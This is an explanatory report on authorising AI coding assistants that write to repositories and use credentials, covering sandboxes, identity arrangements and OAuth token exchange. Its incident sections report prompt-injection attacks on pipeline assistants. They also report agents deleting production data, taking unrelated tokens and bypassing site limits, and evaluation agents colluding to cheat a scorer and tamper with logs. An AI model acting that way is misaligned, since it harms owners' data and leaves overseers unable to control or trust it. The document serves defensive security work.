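# Authorising and auditing AI coding assistants that can write to repositories and use credentials

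## What access a coding assistant holds and how it gets it

An AI coding assistant is a language model with tools that let it read and change code, run commands or call other systems. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Early products only proposed lines for a programmer to accept. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, reports in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that current ones run shell commands, install packages, edit files, use the network and send changes to the shared code on their own. Many developers also switch off the prompts that ask for their approval before these actions.

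All of this requires credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access to a system. Often a developer or a build system already held them before the assistant started, and the assistant can use them because it runs in the same place. An assistant's access therefore depends heavily on where it runs and what credentials are available there. Security teams have long used service accounts to manage programs that hold credentials, and several organisations now propose to govern assistants by the same rules.

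### From an edit to a running system

A repository holds a project's code and its full history of changes. Many organisations keep their repositories on a hosting platform such as GitHub, and developers copy the code to their own machines to work on it. GitHub's recommended workflow begins with a branch, a separate line of work inside the repository where edits don't affect the main code. The developer edits files on the branch and saves each group of edits as a commit, with a short message explaining the change. Pushing sends the commits from the developer's machine to the platform, where colleagues can see them.

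The developer then opens a pull request to ask others to review the change before it joins the main code. Reviewers comment on particular lines, automated checks run, and the developer pushes corrections. Merging adds the branch to the main code. An organisation can turn on branch protection, settings that block a merge until, for example, a certain number of reviewers or a particular team has approved it.

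A build pipeline is an automated system that tests, builds and releases code whenever it changes. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides the pipeline's work into building, testing, packaging and deploying. Building turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Packaging bundles the program with whatever it needs, and deploying puts it on the machines where people use it. A release is a version that reaches users this way. If a team has automated every stage, a merged change can go live without further human action.

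Almost every step needs a credential, and the credentials differ a good deal in what they open.

| Step | Credential in use | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a private repository | The developer's token or SSH key (a key file used for logging in) | Source code, often in many repositories |
| Edit and commit | None, unless the developer signs commits with a personal key | Only the local copy |
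| Push | A token or key with write access | Any branch that the platform's rules leave open |
| Open a pull request | A token with rights over pull requests | The review queue and, through automated checks, sometimes the pipeline |
| Merge | An account with the right to merge | The main code |
| Build and test | The pipeline's own token, plus secrets for outside services | The repository, package stores, test systems |
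| Package and release | Signing keys and deployment credentials | The software that users install, and the live servers |

Write access, the right to add or change content in a repository, is separate from the rights to merge, change settings or read secrets. Chandramouli and colleagues still class it as high risk and want a second developer to review each change before it merges. It is risky partly because the pipeline's instructions are usually ordinary files in the repository, and anyone who can edit them may be able to change what the pipeline does with its credentials. OWASP lists package scripts, workflow files and container definitions among the files that run automatically, in trusted settings and with elevated privileges.

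### The three places an assistant runs

Many assistants run on the developer's own machine, inside a code editor or terminal, under the developer's login. Chandramouli and colleagues note that a developer's workstation typically contains source code, credentials and sensitive material such as software signing keys, and they advise against trusting it as part of the build process. Without extra restrictions, a command the assistant runs can read whatever the developer can. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code has no file restrictions configured by default, so an approved prompt or a shell command can expose authentication keys stored on the computer.

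Vendors limit a coding assistant's access in two ways, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes. A sandbox limits what the assistant's commands can technically access, and an approval policy sets when the assistant must ask for permission. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can write only inside the active workspace and has no network access. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system, and it writes only within the folder where it started. However, it runs simple reading commands without asking, and those can read beyond that folder unless someone turns on the sandbox and adds rules to prevent it.

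The developer is present when a local session starts, but may not watch what follows. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. OpenAI offers a comparable automatic reviewer. It also offers a setting, which it does not recommend, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The same product on the same laptop may therefore run with or without a person checking each command.

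Other assistants run on machines provided by the code platform or the assistant's vendor. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment for each task, with one repository, one branch, at most one pull request and a hard limit of 59 minutes. The agent can push only to its branch and cannot approve or merge its own work. The person who requested the pull request cannot approve it either. In Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, the virtual machine holds a credential with a narrow scope, and a proxy translates it into the user's GitHub token. OpenAI's hosted Codex can use configured secrets while the environment installs software, but the service removes them before the model begins its task. These designs keep the keys on the developer's laptop out of the assistant's reach. Customers can loosen these restrictions, and those who host Claude Code's web sessions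 on their own infrastructure must manage isolation, network traffic and repository credentials themselves.

A person typically starts a hosted assistant's task and reviews the result, but need not watch in between. GitHub's automations can also start the agent without a person, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new bug report. GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation.

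The third location is the build pipeline. To follow Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, an administrator installs an app that can read and write repository contents, issues and pull requests, then usually stores an Anthropic key or token as a pipeline secret. The app also has permissions that other Claude features use, and GitHub does not let the administrator accept only some of them. The app can therefore have more access than the task needs from the first day, without anyone having chosen this. An organisation that wants the narrower set of permissions has to create its own app.

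An assistant running in a pipeline may also have access to the credentials of the job around it. Pipeline jobs receive permissions through tokens, and Microsoft's *Execution context and boundaries* gives GitHub's GITHUB_TOKEN as an example. Many jobs also hold secrets for other services. OWASP warns that review bots in pipelines act on the text of pull requests while they have access to organisation-wide secrets. A comment, an event or a timer starts the run, usually with nobody watching, and in Anthropic's automation mode the results go to a log by default. Anthropic checks that the person behind a comment or pull request has write access, but this check does not apply to timers, which have no author. It also rejects other bots unless an administrator lists them.

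Wherever the assistant runs, it can reach credentials that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI states that code written by an agent can read the key placed in the agent's environment. It advises developers to keep other keys outside that environment and have a broker add them to approved outgoing requests.

### The service account as a model

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. For example, a nightly backup job logs in to a database under its own account name, with a key that only lets it read the tables it copies. Okta, which sells identity software, describes such an account as a static identity in its post *AI agents are not service accounts*. The log records which account did what, and after an incident the administrator only has to replace the credential and trim the permissions.

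hoop.dev's *AI coding agents*, a vendor's blog post, proposes treating an assistant the same way, by giving it a dedicated service account, limiting that account to the roles the task requires, issuing a short-lived token only after a specific request is approved, and logging every action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly recommends that organisations handle AI agents within their existing security frameworks and that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, with software development as one possible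 test case.

Okta's post keeps most of the model that its title seems to reject outright. Okta argues that familiar tools such as temporary access, session recording and audit trails become more important with agents, but that the identity model must change. The dispute is over how far the old rules apply, and two properties of assistants make them harder to apply.

An engineer can read a backup script, list every table it touches and grant access to exactly those. No such list exists for a coding assistant, because it chooses its actions while it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model and changes in the surrounding text or environment. Asked to update a package, an assistant may change one version number, or it may also rewrite a failing test and edit a pipeline file. *The Balkanization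 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement of benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent under realistic prompting. Even a much lower rate would be a serious fault in a backup script. Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. This assumes that somebody knows what the task needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply the rule when an agent's required actions are not fully predictable.

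An assistant can also be steered by prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request, file contents and tool output as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. In an example from OWASP, an attacker files a bug report containing hidden instructions. When a developer asks the assistant to fix the bug, it reads the report and carries out the attacker's instructions with the developer's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need a password. Error messages, web pages and the release notes of third-party packages can carry the same kind of text. So can the rules files that many assistants load at the start of each session, where a planted sentence continues to work in every later session.

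Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many to act for them. Vendors filter out what hostile input they can. GitHub, for example, removes hidden characters and withholds from its agent any comments by people without write access. Anthropic concedes that no system is completely immune. Hostile input can subvert an ordinary program too, but usually through a defect that its developers can find and repair. An assistant is meant to read text and act on it, so no single repair removes the vulnerability. Limits on access still help when filters fail because, as Rashidi observes, a successful injection gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action.

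### Two meanings of authorising

The word "authorise" covers two decisions, usually made by different people. Chandramouli and colleagues use it for granting access, where a system checks a credential and then assigns permissions to whoever presented it. A repository administrator can do this in a minute by selecting a token's permissions. In the US government, authorising also means formally accepting the risk of running a system. A government official, called the authorising official, makes this decision, which is known as an authorisation to operate (ATO).

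Giving an assistant a token and including it in a system's authorisation to operate (ATO) are separate decisions. A developer can give an assistant a working token inside a system whose authorising official does not know about the assistant, and an ATO that covers an assistant does not by itself issue a token. A security officer who asks whether an assistant "is authorised" may therefore be told yes by someone who means only that it has a token.

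### A running example

A fictional organisation has 40 repositories and uses an assistant to update third-party packages in three of them. The assistant opens 20 pull requests a day. It starts with a developer's token that covers all 40 repositories and lasts 90 days.

Access like this can easily remain in place after the reason for it has ended. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an agent whose token dated from a two-week pilot. The token had been created from an existing role and never narrowed, so the agent could read the entire customer table even though it performed only a single lookup.

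In the fictional case, 37 of the 40 repositories have no part in the task. If the assistant works every day, it will use the same token for 1,800 pull requests before the token expires. Package updates also regularly expose the assistant to text written by strangers, because it may read release notes and changelogs to work out what a new version does. If it followed a hostile instruction in one of those notes, its token would let it reach all 40 repositories. If an attacker copies the token on its first day, the copy works for almost three months unless someone notices and revokes the token. Revoking it would also cut off the assistant and anything else the developer runs with the same token.

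## What has gone wrong with this access

In July 2025 an attacker used an overly broad token, much like the one in the fictional case, to put malicious instructions into a coding assistant that Amazon distributes. In other documented failures, outsiders have steered assistants in build pipelines through text that anyone can post. Assistants have also deleted production data using valid access, with no attacker involved, and models have worked around restrictions on their own while trying to finish a task.

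### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs as an extension in the Visual Studio Code editor. Amazon builds the extension from a public repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build configuration held an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". An attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the repository, and the pipeline automatically included that code in a release. AWS does not list the token's permissions, but they included write access to code shipped to users.

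The altered version of Amazon Q was available from 17 to 19 July, according to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*. It contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An assistant that followed this instruction would have used the credentials on the user's machine, so someone with write access to one repository could have reached the accounts of everyone who installed the update.

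AWS found that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer environment changed. A person claiming to be the attacker said the error was deliberate and the aim was to expose Amazon's lax security. Either way, none of Amazon's own controls stopped the code from doing damage. The first version of AWS's notice credited outside security researchers with reporting the change, but a spokesperson later said that staff had found it by inspecting the code.

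A build job normally needs only to read the source, and a read-only token would have stopped the attack at its first step. Matt Moore of Chainguard, which sells supply chain security, told TechTarget that branch protection, signed commits or short-lived credentials might also have prevented it. The token belonged to an automated build rather than to the assistant, so it was already covered by the usual rules for service accounts, which Amazon had not followed.

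### Build pipelines that outsiders could steer

Many projects use assistants in their pipelines to review pull requests and sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can usually file. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that outsiders could take control of three such assistants by planting text for them to read. The assistants were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Each one ran commands and passed credentials out through GitHub itself. The Anthropic and Google tools started automatically, but Copilot started only after someone assigned it the issue containing the text.

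Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tool leaked an Anthropic key and the pipeline's GITHUB_TOKEN. Google's tool posted its Gemini key in a public comment. Copilot exposed four credentials even though GitHub had protected it with an environment variable filter, a secret scanner and a network firewall. Researchers caused these leaks while testing the tools and reported them, so the demonstrated damage was limited to exposed credentials. An attacker could have used a GITHUB_TOKEN to do whatever the workflow's permissions allowed in the repository.

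All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the standard CVSS severity scale, paid a $100 reward and blocked one command. Google paid $1,337 and added protective wording to the model's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its architecture. Its March roadmap had included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic.

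Guan objected that Google's assistant kept the same tools, and that Anthropic had removed one tool instead of granting only those that a security review needs. This is a strong objection, because an attacker can try again with different wording as long as the assistant reads strangers' text in the same environment that holds the secrets. GitHub's plan would deal with more of the problem, but GitHub had not yet carried it out in April.

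Researchers from Novee Security described a similar weakness at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that they tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories, with default configurations, and that a single malicious issue was enough for an attack. They used Claude Code to run commands on the build machine and take GitHub and Anthropic credentials. The Gemini flaw also exposed credentials and could have let attackers tamper with releases. In the Codex workflow, an attacker's instructions could remain in a file that the next run read.

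Anthropic issued several patches. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, which broke existing set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the file as untrusted input.

Underhill calls the flaws critical, which fits Google's score better than the public record of Anthropic's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the Claude Code flaw as medium. The entry covers only one part of the attack, a website that the assistant could contact without permission and that an attacker could use to leak data. Anthropic had patched it and published an advisory on 13 June, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. Nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the research came out, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents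 Against CI/CD*, but SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

The risk depends heavily on who can start the assistant. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that Anthropic's pipeline assistant and other popular ones check for write access by default, but that Anthropic's and OpenAI's have settings that relax this check. A project that wants help with bug reports from the public has an obvious reason to relax it.

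Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, added an assistant of this kind in December 2025. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that it ran with broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could use it to reach the jobs that publish Cline's software. Those jobs held three publishing credentials meant for nightly test versions, but the marketplaces gave them the same power as the credentials for normal releases.

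Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. The security company Snyk records that Cline fixed it on 9 February, within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the findings. Cline then replaced its credentials twice but failed to revoke one token properly. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that on 17 February an unauthorised party used a compromised publishing token to release a version that installed an extra program on users' machines. Cline issued a clean version and revoked the correct token the same day. An assistant that sorts issues does not need to reach publishing jobs, and separating the two would have contained the original flaw. Testing that every old token had stopped working would have prevented the unauthorised release.

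### Data lost without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building applications. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by SFist (2025), he said that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use. Some reports say instead that the agent deleted a code base.

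Replit's platform let an agent in the development environment change live data. The agent deleted data during a code freeze, which offered no protection because it was an instruction to the model and nothing in the database enforced it. Lemkin discovered the deletion and published screenshots of the agent's replies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, which would have contained the failure. It also improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

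A similar failure hit PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took one call and nine seconds, and it removed both the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

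PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so this one could also delete production data. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning its clients met customers whose bookings they could no longer see. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered the data. The permanent loss was therefore smaller than Crane's post suggests, though the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

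Crane wrote as an injured party who had already contacted lawyers, and blames Cursor and Railway for most of what happened. But the account also includes facts that are awkward for PocketOS, such as the readable token and the lack of a recent backup elsewhere. The agent's written "confession" is weaker evidence, because a model generates such an explanation when asked afterwards, and the text may not describe what caused the action. The same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

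Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive actions. Crane concludes that the hosting provider's systems must enforce such limits, through narrower tokens and a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Either would probably have prevented the deletion. Giving the agent a dedicated service account would not have been enough, because it used a token that nobody had issued to it. PocketOS would also have had to keep its other credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

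### Models that worked around restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases involving access tokens. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. In the other case, a company researcher was using the same model when it found that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor a token, and it used one to query the agency's database. Both agencies normally charged for that access, though the data were public.

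In other cases, the model needed no credential. When Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, it found a flaw in a script on the server and used that flaw to run its own commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite an instruction to stop before the final step. It also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide on 18 July, which the department's system flagged as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

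Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools to detect and block such actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that these tools blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. Success on known cases is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. Anthropic is also fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. Restricting the models to a list of approved websites and actions would have contained most of these cases. The agencies could also have issued tokens that allowed only what their public pages needed.

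In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

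noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, probably to learn how the scoring system worked. OpenAI disclosed the break-out on 21 July. Seven per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were false. The agents were permitted to access only their own sandboxes, so narrowing a token's scope would not have helped much. Stronger isolation, with no shared place for agents to leave messages, would have limited the attack. Logs stored beyond the agents' reach would have made the attack easier to reconstruct.

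Cybersecurity evaluations differ from ordinary coding in ways that make misbehaviour more likely. They ask models to find and exploit weaknesses, and often run them without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model with those instructions may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

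Developers usually ask a released assistant to repair or extend software, so the results of these evaluations do not apply directly to their use. However, a coding session may have access to production credentials, which a well-built test would not. The state dashboard case also came from everyday internal use, and the agent at PocketOS was doing routine work when it took a credential unrelated to its task.

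### How often attackers try

The pipeline disclosures showed that attacks through GitHub text can work, but not whether anyone was attempting them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives in full. They collected every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They also added about 48 million items, including comments, from an archive going back to August 2025, and the README files of two million popular repositories.

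Hidden text appeared in 4.9 million of the issues, pull requests and comments. Most of it was notes to human editors or markers left by software tools. Two language models screened the items in turn and kept 13,141, of which 7,890 contained only text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text for AI agents.

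| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or asking them to identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks on someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

About one in 3.3 million items was an attack. Four README files also contained attacks. Most of the other text was harmless, although about 6 per cent of the steering text was self-promotion. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated job and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. More than half addressed a particular assistant that the project runs, and 19 targeted repositories of six large technology companies. A single account posted 11 of the attacks in its own repositories. Some attackers may have been security researchers,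 since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for testing.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks against five current models, using simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, carried them out in eight of the 43 attacks (19 per cent), but took none of those actions when the researchers removed the hidden text. Projects are likely to choose a small, fast model for a job that runs on every new issue. The experiment allowed each model only one response per attack and did not reproduce the projects' real safeguards, so the 19 per cent figure does not estimate how often the attacks would succeed in practice.

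The study also shows that automated alarms can be unreliable. The second screening model labelled 1,019 of the hand-checked items as attacks, but only 32 were. A security team relying on that label would have faced about 30 false alarms for each real attack it caught and missed another 11 attacks that the model had labelled differently.

The share of new issues and pull requests containing hidden text for agents more than doubled between June and September, mainly because more projects were using it to coordinate their own agents. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same marker, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote it might accept it. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

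### The missing limits and the missing numbers

| Case | Access involved | Missing limit | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Build token with write access to the extension's repository | Read-only scope, and a review before release | Amazon |
| Replit, July 2025 | Development agent's access to live data | Separate development and production databases | Replit |
| Cline, February 2026 | Publishing tokens as powerful as those for normal releases | Separation of issue sorting from publishing, and complete revocation | Cline |
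| PocketOS, April 2026 | Hosting token that could delete production data | Narrow tokens, confirmation before deletion, backups elsewhere | Railway, and PocketOS for separate backups and token storage |
| Pipeline disclosures, April and August 2026 | Repository tokens and model vendors' keys | No secrets in jobs that process outsiders' text | The vendors through their defaults, and each project |
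| OpenAI evaluation, July 2026 | None authorised beyond each agent's sandbox | Effective isolation and protected logs | OpenAI |
| Anthropic report, October 2026 | Tokens that public websites gave to visitors | Approved lists of websites and actions | Anthropic, and the agencies for token scope |

Customers of Amazon and Replit could not have set the missing limit themselves, and PocketOS could have set only part of it. An organisation that restricts its own tokens carefully still depends on how its suppliers build and separate their systems.

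These cases don't show how often such failures happen, because they come from people who noticed a failure and published it, and nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Large vendors appear often partly because researchers test their products and the vendors publish reports. Smaller failures may go unnoticed, as the false police tip did for two months. Many accounts also lack basic facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards.

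Rates from continuous monitoring would be more useful, but few companies publish them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses from the model). If each of the fictional organisation's 20 daily pull requests took 50 completions and the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent, its assistant would work around a restriction about once every ten days.

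## Whose identity the assistant acts under

The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database using a token it had found in a file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on identity for AI agents, points out that static keys do not prove who is using them, because any person or program with a copy can make the same call. The hosting provider could not have told the agent from an employee by the token alone.

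A receiving system can make that distinction only if the assistant presents its own identity. Organisations can choose between four arrangements, which differ in the information the receiving system gets about a request and whose permissions it applies.

### Four ways to identify an assistant

When an assistant uses the developer's login, as assistants on a laptop commonly do, the code platform receives its requests in the developer's name and applies the developer's permissions. In the fictional organisation, the log would show the same person's name on all 1,800 pull requests, whether or not that person had looked at any of them. NIST warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user and weakens non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards that a particular person took an action. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October, "I would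 not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

Several assistants can instead share one service account. The platform then receives the account's name and applies its permissions, which have to cover everything any of the assistants does. If one assistant updates packages and another publishes releases, malicious instructions in a release note read by the package updater could lead it to publish a release. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a shared credential makes every agent look identical in the logs.

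When an assistant acts under a shared account, the log also may not show who made the request. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an assistant that grants access to a dashboard through a shared administrator account. When someone later asks why an employee can open the dashboard, the log shows the account's name but not who requested or approved the access. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hurried team running a procurement assistant on an existing account with broad permissions and no named sponsor. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that breach the rules. Reusing an account that already works is an obvious shortcut for a team in that position.

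Giving each assistant its own account, as hoop.dev proposes, prevents confusion between assistants. An administrator can set one assistant's permissions or suspend it without affecting the others. However, the assistant's requests still don't identify the person who started the task. A developer with no right to change a repository could ask the assistant to change it, and the platform would allow the change if the assistant's account had write access.

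Under a linked identity, the assistant has its own account, and each request also carries the identity of the person who made it. Thakker recommends this when an agent does a task for one person, because the platform can refuse anything that either is not allowed to do, and the log records both identities. For an ongoing job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, he would let the agent act under its own identity alone. By this distinction, the fictional package updater should use only its own account for its daily run. If a developer asks it to repair one package, that request should also carry the developer's identity.

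The choice also determines what happens when people leave and when an assistant starts another assistant to do part of the work.

| Arrangement | The person leaves | The assistant starts a second one |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Closing the login can stop the assistant without warning, and any token that survives keeps a former employee's access alive | Both appear as the developer and have all the developer's rights |
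| Shared service account | Work continues, perhaps with nobody responsible; if the person knew the key, every assistant needs a new one | Both appear as the same account |
| Own account | Work continues until someone appoints a new owner or suspends the account | The second appears as the first unless it gets its own account |
| Linked identity | New requests in the person's name fail, and scheduled work needs a new owner | The record can name the person and both assistants, if each handover creates a new token |

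### Putting two names in one token

OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another system without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token with a stated scope, and the other system accepts the token. An extension called token exchange, published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade tokens at that server for a new one. When a developer asks an assistant to update a package, the exchange can work as follows:

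1. The developer signs in, and the server issues a token that identifies the developer.
2. The assistant proves its own identity and obtains its own token.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the server and asks for narrow access to one system, such as the right to push a branch to one repository. The standard calls the developer's token the subject token and the assistant's the actor token.
4. The server checks both tokens, applies its policy on whether this assistant may act for this developer, and issues a new token.
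5. The assistant presents the new token to the code platform, which verifies the server's signature and reads both names.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields. The `sub` field identifies the developer and the `act` field identifies the assistant. Other fields specify which system should accept the token, the token's scope and when it expires. If the server leaves out `act`, the platform receives only the developer's name, as with a borrowed login. RFC 8693 permits this, calling it impersonation, and uses the term delegation when the token names both. The standard also leaves the server's policy to determine whether the new token has a narrower scope, so an organisation could install token exchange and still issue tokens as broad as the old ones.

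If a second assistant makes a further exchange, the new token names the second assistant in the outer `act` field and the first assistant inside that field. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system bases its decision on the person and the current assistant. It doesn't use the earlier assistants to decide access, though their names can help an investigator. An exchanged token doesn't automatically stop working when the original does. If a developer leaves the organisation at noon, a token exchanged at 11.55 may keep working until it expires, which is one reason to keep lifetimes short.

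Ordinary OAuth scopes are often broad categories, such as write access to code. Biometric Update describes another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program ask for one action on one resource. An assistant could use it to ask for permission to open a pull request in a single repository.

### Proving identity without a stored password

The assistant has to prove its own identity before any exchange, and storing a password for this would create another secret that could be stolen. Instead, a system that already has reliable information about the assistant, such as the platform that started it, can confirm its identity.

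Build pipelines commonly get temporary credentials through OpenID Connect, an authentication standard built on OAuth. The pipeline platform gives each job a signed token that lists the job's repository, branch and workflow. The job presents this token to a cloud provider, which an administrator has already configured to trust the platform's tokens for a particular repository and branch. The provider checks the signature and the listed details, then returns a temporary credential. The organisation never has to store a cloud password in the pipeline.

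SPIFFE is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities across many kinds of servers. Each program has a name in the form of an address, such as `spiffe://example.org/package-updater`. SPIRE, software that implements the framework, runs a small helper on each machine. When a program requests its identity, the helper gets facts about it from the operating system or container platform, such as its user account or container image, and compares them with entries an administrator has made, a check called attestation. If the facts match an entry, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token containing its name.

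Attestation establishes which program is running, but not whose instructions it is following. An assistant that follows malicious instructions in a release note runs from the same container image, so it still passes the check. Laptops are also harder to cover than servers. On a laptop, the assistant usually runs under the developer's own user account, and NIST notes that local deployment makes it hard to keep a central record of agent identities.

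### What access remains

With a linked identity, the assistant's effective permission is the intersection of what the person may do, what the assistant's account may do, and what the task allows:

effective permission = person ∩ assistant ∩ task

Suppose the fictional developer may read, push a branch, open a pull request and merge in all 40 repositories. Counting each right in each repository separately, that makes 160 permissions. The assistant's account has nine, because it has the first three rights in the three repositories where it updates packages. The task is to update one package in one of those repositories, so it allows only those three rights there. The developer and the assistant's account both have these three permissions, so the assistant ends up with three of the 160 it had under the developer's token.

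A hostile release note could still contain instructions to change any of the 40 repositories. The assistant's account blocks access to 37 of them, and the task's limits block the other two package repositories. If a colleague with read-only access starts the same task, the intersection of permissions allows only reading. If the assistant acted under its own account alone, it could push a branch for someone who had no right to push one.

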